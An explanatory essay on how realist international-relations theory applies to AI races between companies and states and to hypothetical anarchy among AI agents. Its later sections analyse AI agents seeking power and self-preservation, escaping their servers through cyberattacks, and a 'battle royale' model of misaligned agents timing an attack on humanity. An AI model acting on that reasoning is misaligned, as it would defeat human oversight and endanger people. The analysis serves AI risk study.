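# How AI races between companies and states are confused with anarchy among AI agents

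## Why realists expect competition where no authority stands above the actors

In writing about artificial intelligence, the claim that "rivals who cannot trust each other must race for power" can describe two different situations. The rivals may be two governments, such as those of the United States and China, each worried that the other will have more capable AI first. Or they may be two AI agents (AI systems that pursue goals over many steps with little human direction), each unable to tell what the other will do with the money or computers it controls. The difference matters because the reasoning behind the claim comes from a theory about states.

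That theory is realism, the school of international relations that explains state behaviour by the pursuit of power and security. Earlier realists such as Hans Morgenthau attributed the struggle for power to human nature. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz explained it by the absence of a world government, and his version is called structural realism. Writers on AI mostly draw on this version, and "realism" refers to it from here on unless the text says otherwise.

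### Anarchy, self-help and the security dilemma

In this literature, anarchy means the absence of an authority above the actors that can protect them and enforce their agreements. It does not mean disorder, since states in anarchy still trade, sign treaties and exchange ambassadors. Within a country, the victim of a burglary can call the police, and the winner of a lawsuit can count on officials to collect the money. But a state whose neighbour invades it or breaks a treaty can only ask other states for help, and they will consider their own interests before answering. The political scientist John Mearsheimer compares this to a world with no 911 number to call, according to the Virginia Quarterly Review.

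An actor with no authority above it must protect itself, which realists call self-help, because nobody else has a duty to protect it. It can have allies but cannot rely on them. Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, called alliances "temporary marriages of convenience", since an ally may later become an enemy.

A side effect of self-help is the security dilemma, in which what one actor does to be safer makes others less safe, so they respond in kind. Suppose two neighbouring states want only to be left alone. One of them, unsure of the other, raises three new armoured divisions to defend its border. The neighbour can count the tanks but cannot tell whether they are meant for defence or attack, so it raises three divisions of its own. The first state has now spent a good deal of money, is no safer than before, and has what looks like new evidence that its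 neighbour has hostile plans. Robert Jervis's classic 1978 article on the dilemma examined two of the circumstances that affect how bad it gets, uncertainty and the balance between offence and defence. Where defending is much easier than attacking, a state can make itself fairly safe without threatening others.

### From five assumptions to a contest for power

The security dilemma shows how two peaceable states can end up competing. Realists claim something more general, that states in anarchy will tend to compete whatever their character. Mearsheimer derives this from five assumptions:

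1. The international system is anarchic. It consists of independent states with no central authority above them.
2. Every state has some offensive capability, meaning some way to hurt other states and possibly to destroy them. Even without weapons, Mearsheimer notes, the people of one state could attack those of another with their hands and feet.
3. No state can be certain of another's intentions. A neighbour may in fact be harmless, but nobody can know this with complete confidence, and intentions can change quickly.
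4. The most basic motive of states is survival, by which Mearsheimer means keeping their sovereignty.
5. States are instrumentally rational: they think strategically about how to survive. They still make mistakes, because their information is imperfect and their rivals have reasons to bluff about their strength and hide their aims.

Mearsheimer stresses that these assumptions lead to competition only when combined. He does not assume that states are aggressive, and the only motive he gives them, survival, is defensive.

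Realists start from two premises: states can harm one another, and none can prove that it never will. An attack is therefore always possible, however unlikely. A state that puts survival first finds even an unlikely attack hard to ignore, because it may not get a second chance if it loses its sovereignty, and so states fear one another. Mearsheimer thinks this fear rises and falls but never becomes trivial. He gives the example of German reunification, when Britain and France immediately began to think about the dangers of a united Germany, even though they had been West Germany's allies for almost forty-five years.

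Under anarchy, a state that fears another has no authority to call on, and nobody will punish an aggressor except third parties that find it in their interest. So each state relies on self-help. A rational state that must secure its own survival will notice that its safety in a war depends much more on its strength relative to its opponent's than on its absolute strength. It will therefore want relative power and regard a rival's gain as its own loss. Since other states reason the same way, each one's effort to gain power raises the amount the others need.

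The concern with relative power also hinders agreements that would benefit everyone. If a trade deal is worth 10 to one state and 15 to another, the first may refuse it because the other's extra 5 could one day pay for weapons. Fear of cheating is another obstacle, especially in military matters, where a state that secretly breaks an agreement might gain a decisive lead before its partner can react. Mearsheimer accepts that states can still cooperate. Germany and the Soviet Union cooperated against Poland in 1939, and the superpowers signed arms control treaties during the Cold War. On this view, however, cooperation cannot remove the underlying competition. Mearsheimer adds that political competition, unlike economic competition, can lead to war and even the total destruction of a state, so states may see each other as potentially deadly enemies.

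Since the derivation uses all five assumptions, it breaks if any one of them goes, and it breaks in a different place each time.

Anarchy would end if an authority above the states were both able and willing to protect them. States would still have weapons and be unsure of one another, but a threatened state could turn to that authority, so building up its own forces would no longer be its only recourse. If the authority were too weak to help, or uninterested in helping, states would still have to rely on self-help. If states instead lacked offensive capability, a neighbour's hostile intentions would be harmless because it would have no means of acting on them.

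If states were certain of each other's intentions, they would fear and arm against only the neighbours they knew to be hostile. If they all knew each other to be peaceful, they would have no reason to arm. But they would also need to be certain of future intentions, because a different government could replace a neighbour's present one next year.

Realists also assume that states put survival first and respond to danger rationally. A state that did not care about its sovereignty, or cared more about some other goal, might see the danger and still let a neighbour absorb it. A frightened state that wanted to survive but was not rational might arm, appease, or carry on out of habit. The theory could not predict what such a state would do, including whether it would keep the peace.

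More generally, removing an assumption removes one reason for competing but not any others. Morgenthau believed that states have a will to power. Such states would keep competing even if they could read each other's intentions perfectly, because they would want power for its own sake. So an argument that one of the five assumptions fails in some setting is a reason not to use this theory there, but it does not show that the setting is safe. Critics dispute some of the assumptions even for states, and structural realists themselves treat the theory as conditional. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, Waltz granted that a theory stops applying once the conditions it assumes have changed, and then asked what sort of change would be deep enough to transform international politics.

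Mearsheimer (2026) argues in *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy* that no such change has come. He reviews 226 years of great-power competition and reaches the same conclusion as he did in 1994. The magazine India's World, in its summary of the article, quotes the line "States in anarchy have no choice but to compete". According to that summary, there were nine great-power wars between 1800 and 1945, when the system had several great powers. During the Cold War, when it had two, the United States and the Soviet Union competed intensely but never fought each other directly. Both periods were anarchic, so anarchy alone cannot explain how often competition turns into war. Realists attribute much of the difference to the distribution of power among states.

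Structural realists also disagree about how much power a state should want. The National Interest's *The Best Defense* asks, in terms borrowed from the economist Herbert Simon, whether states "satisfice", struggling for power only until they feel reasonably secure, or maximise. Defensive realists, led by Waltz, take the first view. They argue that when a state becomes much stronger than the others, those states have reason to balance against it by building up their own forces or forming an alliance, so beyond some point extra power brings extra danger. Offensive realists, led by Mearsheimer, hold that a larger advantage makes a state safer and that the best position is that of a hegemon, a state so dominant that its survival is almost guaranteed. Gowan's *A Calculus of Power* connects this to Thomas Hobbes's remark that a man cannot be sure of keeping what he has without acquiring more, and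 concludes that in Mearsheimer's world "there is no such thing as a satisfied state". The disagreement affects how to read the sentence about rivals who must race for power. If the offensive realists are right, the race has no natural stopping point short of hegemony. On the defensive view, rivals must look after their own security, but whether this requires a race depends on the circumstances.

### Levels of analysis

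Each step of the derivation concerns states. Whether it also applies to other actors depends partly on the level of analysis, which is the kind of actor or system at which an explanation operates, such as persons, states, or the system of states.

The idea owes much to Waltz's earlier book *Man, the State, and War* (1959), which sorted explanations of war into three "images". In the first, wars are caused by human nature or by particular leaders such as Napoleon. In the second, they are caused by the internal character of states. Examples include Lenin's theory of imperialism, which claims that capitalist states go to war because they need new markets, and the more familiar idea that undemocratic governments start wars. In the third, the cause is the system of states, in which wars occur because nothing prevents them. Waltz gave the system the most weight but did not think it sufficient to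 explain war. In his account, anarchy is a permissive cause. It allows wars to happen, while the aims and quarrels that set off a particular war come from leaders and states.

In *The Level-of-Analysis Problem in International Relations*, J. David Singer (1961) complained that scholars had "roamed up and down the ladder of organizational complexity", writing about the whole system, nations, pressure groups or individuals as the needs of the moment required. He compared levels of analysis to map projections, which distort different regions and suit different purposes. Studies of the whole system tend to make states look more alike, and more controlled by their surroundings, than they are. Studies of individual states tend to exaggerate the differences between them, often in favour of the author's own country. Singer did not prefer either level, but advised scholars to choose one deliberately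 and keep to it throughout a study.

Singer illustrates the reason for that advice with two propositions. The first, about the system, is that it tends to divide into two camps when two of the most powerful states are in political conflict. The second, about the state, is that a powerful state in conflict with a near equal tends to press its weaker neighbours to join its coalition. Both describe the same sort of events, but evidence for one is not yet evidence for the other. The system could divide without any pressure from the great powers if weaker states picked sides out of their own fear, and it could stay undivided despite heavy pressure if the neighbours refused to join. Singer concluded that findings from different levels cannot simply be added together, and that someone has to translate them first.

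The realist assumptions about survival and anarchy can also hold for a state without holding for its members. A state that puts its own survival first may, for that very reason, order its soldiers into battles that many of them will not survive. States may live in anarchy while the people inside each of them live under police and courts, and the government over those people does not create an authority above the states.

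A related choice is the unit, the thing that counts as one actor in a theory. *“Level of Analysis” and “Unit of Analysis”* (2007) argues that scholars have often confused the unit with the level. It defines the level as a matter of how to study and the unit as a matter of what to study. In realism the unit is the state. In writing about AI it could be a state, a company, a model, or a single running copy of a model, and the five assumptions might be true of one and false of another. A writer who applies a conclusion about one kind of actor to another needs a bridging premise, an added assumption that justifies the step.

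Writers on AI use realism to explain why the companies and governments that build AI might be caught in a builder race, a competition to have more capable AI sooner. They also use it to predict how AI agents themselves would behave under agent anarchy, a condition in which the agents deal with one another and no authority protects them or enforces their agreements.

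## Competition among the companies and governments building AI

When writers apply realism to the race to build AI, the actors are human organisations, both companies and governments. They compete for AI much as states once competed for battleships or nuclear weapons. Only the governments are in the position that realists describe, with no higher authority over them.

### Why rivalry between companies is not anarchy

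When two companies in one country hurry to release a better model, they are market rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic compete fiercely, but both are American companies under the same courts, police and regulators. If one broke into the other's computers, the victim could go to the FBI, and it could sue over a broken contract. Business failure is also unlike conquest, since the failed company's investors lose money and its engineers find other jobs, perhaps at the rival.

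Market rivalry can still be dangerous. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains five essays on competition for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do. In one, the policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that companies already cut corners. At the time, the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each said the company might relax its safeguards if others did so. Two years earlier, companies had sometimes held back a finished model for many months, but by 2025 they typically gave outside testers between a few days and a few weeks. Brundage grants that better testing procedures explain some of the change, but not all of it, since companies still released models with faults they knew about or could easily have found.

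Competition among companies differs from anarchy because a government can impose the same safety rules on every company in its territory, so that none loses ground by obeying. Imposing no rules is a political choice that lobbying can affect. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before release. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The bill's opponents were using competition between states, which have no regulator above them, as a reason not to regulate companies.

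Companies in different countries are a mixed case. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) reports that Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on the outputs of its models. A US court would struggle to enforce a judgment in China, so Anthropic's best hope is its own government, and the dispute becomes one between states. Foreign governments may also see little difference between a company and its state. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research showing that Chinese military analysts treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as an extension of American state power. A company can therefore matter a great deal to the rivalry between states even though it is itself subject to law.

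### A race in which teams trade safety for speed

The classic model of an AI race, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), applies to both companies and countries. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, however careful the other teams were.

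A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* = 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if *e* = 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In an example with two teams, *e* = 1 and µ = 1, neither team knows how capable either team is. Both begin with complete safety, so each has a 50% chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety from 1 to 0.99, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point, which raises its expected value by 0.01. It also accepts a 1% chance of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected value by 0.005. The team therefore gains by cutting safety, and the other team has the same incentive. Both keep cutting until *s* = 0.5, which raises the chance of a disaster from zero to 50%. They stop there because half of all wins now end in disaster,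 so an extra percentage point of winning adds only 0.005, which the added risk cancels out.

In general, the teams settle at a safety level of *s* = µ/(*en*), where *n* is the number of teams, or at complete safety if µ is at least as large as *en*. Having five teams instead of two would raise the chance of disaster to 80%, while keeping two teams and lowering enmity to 0.5 would reduce it to zero. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust between teams and merging projects. The danger also falls when skill matters more than risk-taking, which the model represents as a higher µ.

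Their most surprising result is that if each of the two teams in the example learns its own capability, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67%, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks to make up for it. If the teams also learn each other's capability, the chance is still about 67%. The leader then wins for certain, but it takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. By contrast, Sarah Kreps, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, fears a long period in which states cannot tell how far their rivals have got and misjudge one another. She argues that a faster and more open race might be safer. The two positions are compatible, since the disaster in the model is an accident with the AI and Kreps is mainly worried about war.

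Armstrong and colleagues do not mention anarchy, but their result depends on nobody being able to make all the teams choose *s* = 1. A government might be able to make companies in its own country do so, but nobody can make governments do it. Realism could help explain enmity, which the model takes as given. A realist would expect high enmity even between two peaceable states, because each must worry about what the other could do with such a powerful technology.

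### Why the premises for racing may be reasons not to race

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) replies to the case for such a project by adopting two premises from advocates of racing, without defending either. One is that the first state to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every cognitive task, would gain a military advantage decisive enough to overcome nuclear deterrence. The other is that states are well-informed, rational actors that put their own survival first, as defensive realists expect.

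Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts these premises should expect a war. If American ASI would leave China defenceless, China has reason to attack the datacentres and chip factories before the project is finished. The United States could avoid an attack only if China did not understand what ASI meant, did not know how far the project had got, or thought it could win the race itself. If China did not understand what ASI meant, it would not be racing, and the United States would have no rival to race. The project would be very hard to hide because of the size of the datacentres and the energy they use. And if China thought it could win, the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

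They also expect a greater risk of losing control. A system that could defeat any army would be catastrophic if nobody could restrain it. It would also have to improve very quickly, because otherwise other states could catch up or intervene. That would leave developers the least time to work out how to control it.

The remaining danger is to democracy at home. The few people in charge of an ASI would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which would make a coup much easier. This is a strong reply to those who want the United States to win for democracy's sake, but it fits the realist premise less well. In realist theory, states want to keep their sovereignty, and a country that falls to a domestic coup is still sovereign, so an argument based on the state's survival has to rest on the dangers of war and loss of control.

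Given these dangers, Katzke and Futerman call an ASI race a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. They reject the view that it is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In their illustration, both states get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each state therefore does best by doing what it expects the other to do. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. That is why they think an agreement could survive imperfect inspections.

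Much depends on the payoffs, though. If racing alone were worth 12 instead of 2, the same game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which fear of a rival leads a state to build ASI. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of an ASI that it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. Suppose it also considers Chinese dominance as bad as a loss of control. If it puts survival first, it will build. An agreement would change that decision only if it reduced the 20% chance to below 10%.

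Researchers disagree about whether inspectors could provide that assurance. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that military and civilian AI are so similar and so intertwined that checking one would expose secrets about the other. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to keep military systems recognisable. Katzke and Futerman agree that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to work, but they expect an ASI project to stand out because it would need the largest datacentres. They concede this could change if developers learned to spread training over many smaller sites.

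### What RAND's neutral model finds

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) is mainly about whether a race is a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who work at the American research organisation RAND, wanted a "mathematically neutral" model that people on both sides of the policy debate could use.

Two countries simultaneously choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. One will reach AGI first and receive *A*, while the other will receive *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger. A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), which is its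 extra chance of coming first multiplied by the advantage of being first. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is greater than *c*, and a coordination game with the same structure as a trust dilemma if it is smaller.

Suppose that *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3. The gain from accelerating alone is then 0.2 × 80, or 16. The expected payoffs for a small and a large danger are:

| Choices | Danger costs each country 10 | Danger costs each country 30 |
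| --- | --- | --- |
| Both keep to the baseline | 60 each | 60 each |
| Only one accelerates | 66 for it, 34 for the other | 46 for it, 14 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 30 each |

When the danger lowers each country's payoff by 10, a country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, so both accelerate and end up with 50 instead of 60. When the loss is 30, neither has a reason to accelerate first. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate should still do so, since it will lose the 30 anyway and holding back would only lower its chance of winning. This last result assumes that a second racer adds no further danger, which Abraham and colleagues list among the assumptions that later work might change.

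They also consider a race over many rounds, in which AGI may or may not arrive in each one and countries earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. In this version, restraint is easier to sustain when AGI seems far off, because the interim earnings then count for more, so an agreement would be hardest to keep when AGI seemed close. Suppose the danger amounts to a loss of 10 and each country commits to one pace until AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, restraint holds as long as steady development earns about 0.7 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, the difference has to be more than 6.

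Abraham and colleagues conclude that countries will have reason to accelerate until they share an understanding of the risks and can check on one another. They assume that governments steer their companies, that both countries see the same risks and rewards, and that the size of the prize does not affect the size of the danger. Katzke and Futerman would dispute the last assumption, since they argue that a decisive advantage brings greater danger. Root (2026) adds risks that accumulate over time in a newer set of RAND models, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, and finds that these too could create conditions for cooperation.

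### Deterrence by sabotage

Katzke and Futerman count an attack on a rival's datacentres among the dangers of a race. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) presents the threat of such an attack as a way to keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They begin from the realist account of states under anarchy.

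Hendrycks and colleagues propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, named after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side expects to be destroyed if it attacks. A state that tries to dominate the others through AI should expect them to disable its project. They might begin by spying on its developers, then secretly tamper with the training so that the finished system performs poorly. If that failed, they could openly attack the datacentre or its power plant, first with cyberweapons and then with missiles. As a last resort, they could threaten targets unrelated to AI. The researchers believe that powerful states are already in this position, because datacentres are hard to protect. Building one underground can take three to five times as long and still leaves it open to hackers and disloyal staff. To keep the standoff stable, the researchers advise states to make the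 stages of escalation known in advance, build datacentres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody bombs an ordinary consumer service by mistake.

The proposal rests on two separate threats to a state's survival. A rival that builds a superintelligent AI could keep control of it and use it to dominate everyone else, or could lose control of it and get everyone killed, including its own people. Sabotage would prevent either outcome, so the two threats are easy to treat as one problem.

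Most other measures affect the two threats differently. The fear of a rival's success, which is the fear that realists describe, depends on what the rival might want to do with its power, but even a loyal ally could cause an accident by losing control of its AI. A breakthrough in controlling AI would make an accident less likely but a rival's project more likely to succeed, so a state could end up more afraid than before. Reassurance could make a rival's success less frightening, but even a promise that everyone believed would not protect against an accident. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could show, for instance through public commitments, that it would not use powerful AI to threaten the survival of other states. They admit that this is hard, because an aggressive government could make the same promises while it waited, and a peaceful one could be replaced.

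Deterrence by sabotage also works only if states take these threats seriously enough to attack. Patell and Guest note that researchers disagree widely about how likely a preventive war is, with Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon doubts that AGI could remove the threat of nuclear retaliation, since a defender could use decoys, move its weapons around or keep them off computer networks. Karl Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe, so a state might attack to prevent a breakthrough that was never possible. Brundage questions the comparison with the Cold War because the superpowers had many years to work out a stable standoff, whereas the strategic position in AI might change within weeks or months.

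If deterrence fails, Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials will accept a 10 percent or higher chance of losing control of AI if the alternative is falling behind a rival. By comparison, they report that the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

### Is there a race at all?

These models show what would happen if builders raced, but not whether they are racing. That is hard to settle partly because the word "race" covers several contests. In their edited collection, Kreps and colleagues mention one article that counts five races between the United States and China alone.

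American officials say there is a race. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is titled *Winning the Race* and makes global dominance its goal. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a House Republican as saying that "we are in an arms race with China", and cites senators from both parties who want to beat China at AI. The United States has also restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022. China's government announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the heads of several Chinese AI companies have said they want to build AGI. A realist could add that China's present plans offer little reassurance, because China could change them.

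Several writers replied that this was not a race between states for AGI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, acknowledges the rhetoric of such a race but denies that one is under way. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the argument that the US-China race for dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one. According to that argument, the real AGI race is between companies, most of them American.

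In 2026 Transformer, a publication on AI policy, set out much of the evidence on whether China is racing to build AGI. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has made no concerted effort to gather the country's computing power for one large project. Zhipu AI, a Chinese company with AGI ambitions, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. The article also shows that the idea of a race has been useful to American companies. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI sought billions of dollars from the government, warning American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". One of the officials later concluded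 that this was a sales pitch. That is a reason to check such claims, which may be true even when they help the companies making them.

Arbel and Tokson object to the idea that AI development is a race. They argue that it has no finish line like the Moon landing and that leads do not last because knowledge leaks. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model of its own. A leader that speeds up may therefore speed up its rivals. Their argument is weakest where AI systems improve their successors, since a small lead might then grow. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent this, but if they are wrong, being first could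 matter a great deal.

The critics do not deny that companies are racing. The evidence that states are racing for AGI is much clearer for Washington than for Beijing. This difference need not count against realism. Transformer reports that Chinese policymakers tend to compare AI to electricity, while many Americans compare it to nuclear weapons. On the premises that Katzke and Futerman examine, a government that does not expect AI to bring a decisive military advantage has no reason to race for it.

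Talk of a race may nonetheless bring one about. Arbel and Tokson argue that such talk creates a security dilemma, because each country reads the other's investments as a sign of hostile aims. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that China may feel compelled to race if the idea of a race takes hold, even if it is not racing now. In a trust dilemma with Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, even a state that wants to hold back will race if it thinks the chance that the other side will hold back is below one in nine.

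### What these accounts assume about AI

Each of these accounts says a good deal about what companies or governments want and very little about the AI they are building. Usually the AI either does what its builder intends or fails as an accident:

- In *Racing to the Precipice*, the winner's AI succeeds or causes a disaster, and the odds depend only on the winner's precautions.
- In *The Manhattan Trap*, an ASI gives overwhelming power to whoever controls it, or else escapes control. Katzke and Futerman explain that it might seek power for itself, but in their game this only makes racing less attractive to states.
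- In RAND's model, AGI brings benefits to both countries, and an AI that nobody controls is part of a shared cost that also includes misuse and war.
- In *Superintelligence Strategy*, a state keeps control of its AI or loses it. Hendrycks and colleagues come closest to treating AI as a contender, warning that the drive for dominance could hand victory "not to any state, but to the AIs themselves". Even so, the deterrence they propose operates between states.

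None of the three game models includes an AI system that chooses its own strategy, and none includes two AI systems that have to deal with each other.

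## The argument that AI agents would live in anarchy among themselves

In models of a race between AI builders, people make the decisions and AI is a prize or a hazard. Other writers apply realists' reasoning about states to AI agents themselves. They ask what an agent would do if it had goals to protect, other agents could harm it, and it had nobody to turn to for help. Dan Hendrycks, who also helped devise the proposal for deterrence by sabotage, has made the fullest case that such an agent would seek power for much the same reasons as a state.

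### Why an agent with modest goals might still want power

A more familiar argument about power-seeking AI, made without reference to other agents, is that an agent with almost any goal will do better if it has more money, more computing power and nobody able to switch it off. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because agents with different final goals converge on the same means. For example, a coffee-making robot has a reason to disable its off switch, since it cannot make coffee while it is off.

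Hendrycks thinks this argument is weaker than it seems. If power means the ability to achieve goals, then power is useful almost by definition, but it may still not be worth seeking. A commuter who hates traffic could run for president to travel by motorcade, but would do better to avoid rush hour. A robot sent to buy milk doesn't have time to become a billionaire first. Seeking power also invites retaliation, and an agent's values may rule it out. An agent may even serve its goal best by giving up power. For example, an agent guarding a database might respond to a break-in by shutting down the server it runs on.

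Realism gives a reason to seek power that is missing from these examples. The robot buying milk can ignore power partly because nobody is likely to destroy it on the way. A state with modest aims must still care about its power if its neighbours could conquer it, and the same might be true of an AI agent with modest aims among agents that could delete it. Structural realists reach this conclusion whatever a state's character, which makes their approach attractive for AI, where researchers often cannot tell what goals a system has acquired in training.

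### Fitting the realist assumptions to AI agents

Hendrycks gives the most weight to two of the realist assumptions, that actors put survival first and that no higher authority exists to protect them.

He gives two arguments that agents will try to survive. The first, instrumental convergence, is that an agent that no longer exists cannot pursue its other goals. The second, selection, applies even if most agents start out indifferent to their own survival. If only ten agents in a thousand take steps to avoid deletion, but those ten keep running and copy themselves while operators retire the rest, agents that protect themselves will eventually be the majority, even if no agent changes its goals.

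Whether an agent has a protector depends on its situation. An agent that could entrust its safety to a strong authority, as citizens do where the police are reliable, would have less reason to seek power. Hendrycks describes four situations in which it could not:

- The agent operates outside the control of any company or government. It would not necessarily have legal rights, so if another agent attacked it, it might have no court or police force to go to.
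- The agent takes part in crime. Asking the police for help could lead to its own destruction, so it has to build up its own power, as crime syndicates do.
- The agent's surroundings become unstable. A competitor might destroy the company that runs it, or a world war or a very deadly pandemic might leave no institution able to protect it. The agent might then use cyberattacks to break out of its servers and spread across the internet, where it would have to defend itself.
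- The agent advises political leaders or helps to run a military. Hendrycks expects it to seek power for the same reasons that states do today, although here it is the state that has no protector to begin with.

Mazarr (2026), in *AI as Strategist*, imagines a more extreme version of the political and military case. In this scenario, countries compete for advantage with the guidance of AI models, which mostly play against the models that guide other countries. Events move at machine speed, so leaders are often afraid to take back control. Mazarr doubts that leaders would ever hand over these decisions completely, but he thinks they could go very far in relying on AI.

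Hendrycks covers the remaining assumptions more briefly. Agents can be attacked, for instance by hackers who destroy them. Developers often give agents long-term goals and try to make them rational. Long-term goals matter because an agent that cared only about the next hour would gain little from preparing for threats next year. Finally, agents may be unsure of one another's intentions, so none could credibly promise to stay peaceful.

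Together, the assumptions could produce a security dilemma among agents, even if no agent hates another or wants anything that another has. Suppose that two agents have escaped their developers' control and each wants only to work on a long mathematical project. They run on different servers, and each could probably break into the other's. One of them buys spare servers and studies ways of breaking into computers, so that it can survive an attack and hit back. The other agent sees this as preparation for an attack and does the same. Both now use resources for security that they had meant to use for mathematics.

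It is unclear how far such a contest would go, as it is for states. An agent could seek power defensively, by making itself stronger, or offensively, by weakening agents that might threaten it. But other agents could band together against any agent that sought too much power, which is the balancing that defensive realists expect among states. Hendrycks points out that an agent would not find power steadily easier to win as it became more intelligent, because its rivals would be getting more intelligent too.

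Hendrycks claims only that some AI agents might live like this, in some circumstances, and says the conditions may not always hold. He also treats the conditions as things to change. Research on transparency could let agents verify one another's intentions, which would give them less to fear, and research on control could let them make credible commitments not to attack. Better shared defences against cyberattacks and biological weapons would make it harder for any agent to dominate the others, though agents might still want enough power to feel safe. These remedies address intentions and the means of attack, but none provides an authority to protect the agents, which is the remedy realist theory would suggest first.

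### A fight until one agent is left

In a cruder version of the argument, popular in online discussion of AI risk, the world fills up with misaligned agents that fight until only one is left. Misaligned agents are those whose goals differ from the goals of the people or organisations they are supposed to work for. In this version, each agent wants to turn as much of the universe as possible into a different thing. An agent that wants paperclips and one that wants pencils cannot both succeed, so one must eventually destroy the other. Even a software update may create an enemy, if the old version wants blue paperclips and the new one wants red.

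Each agent must then decide when to move against humanity. If it waits, it grows stronger and has a better chance of defeating humanity, but it will also have more rivals to defeat afterwards. In a simple model, the agent's overall chance of winning is its chance of defeating humanity divided by the number of agents in the contest, assuming each is equally likely to win the final struggle.

Suppose the first agent has a 1% chance of beating humanity today, and this chance doubles every year while the number of agents grows by half. After seven years the agent is certain to beat humanity, and its chance of winning everything has risen from 1% to almost 6%. Waiting longer would only add rivals, so it attacks. If instead its chance of beating humanity grows by half each year and the number of agents doubles, its chance of winning everything is highest today, at 1%, so it should attack at once,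 although it will almost certainly fail. In this model, agents that improve slowly are the most likely to attack early, and people would see many failed attacks before a successful one.

The agents might do better by joining forces against humanity first, but each would have to trust the others not to strike during the alliance. In one model of this choice, two agents each score 50 if both wait and 20 if both strike. If only one strikes, it scores 51 and its victim scores 10. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both strike. But if striking alone scored 49 instead of 51, each agent would prefer to wait as long as it expected the other to wait. An outside enforcer could also keep the alliance together, but the only candidates strong enough would be other agents that want both allies gone.

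The battle royale argument needs several assumptions that Hendrycks does not make, the most important of which is about the agents' goals. In his account, agents with compatible goals may still compete because they fear one another. In the battle royale, they fight because of what they want, so the argument is closer to Morgenthau's will to power than to structural realism.

The argument also assumes that agents with incompatible goals can't make a deal. If one agent wants red paperclips and another wants blue ones, they could agree to make 70% red and 30% blue, in proportion to their strength, and avoid the losses from fighting. They might not trust each other to keep the agreement, but that problem comes from anarchy, not from their goals. The argument further assumes that every new version of a system is a separate unit with its own interests.

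Structural realists do not generally expect a system of states to shrink to a single state. Some versions of the battle royale include balancing, with agents helping humanity to stop whichever agent is about to win. The fight might then go on for a long time without a winner.

### When humanity is one side and AI is the other

The battle royale contains two conflicts, one among the agents and one between the agents and humanity. A dispute between two agents over a server is a different problem from a dispute between an agent and the people who want to switch it off. Writers often treat the two conflicts as one, partly because both involve misaligned agents and both can be described in the language of international relations.

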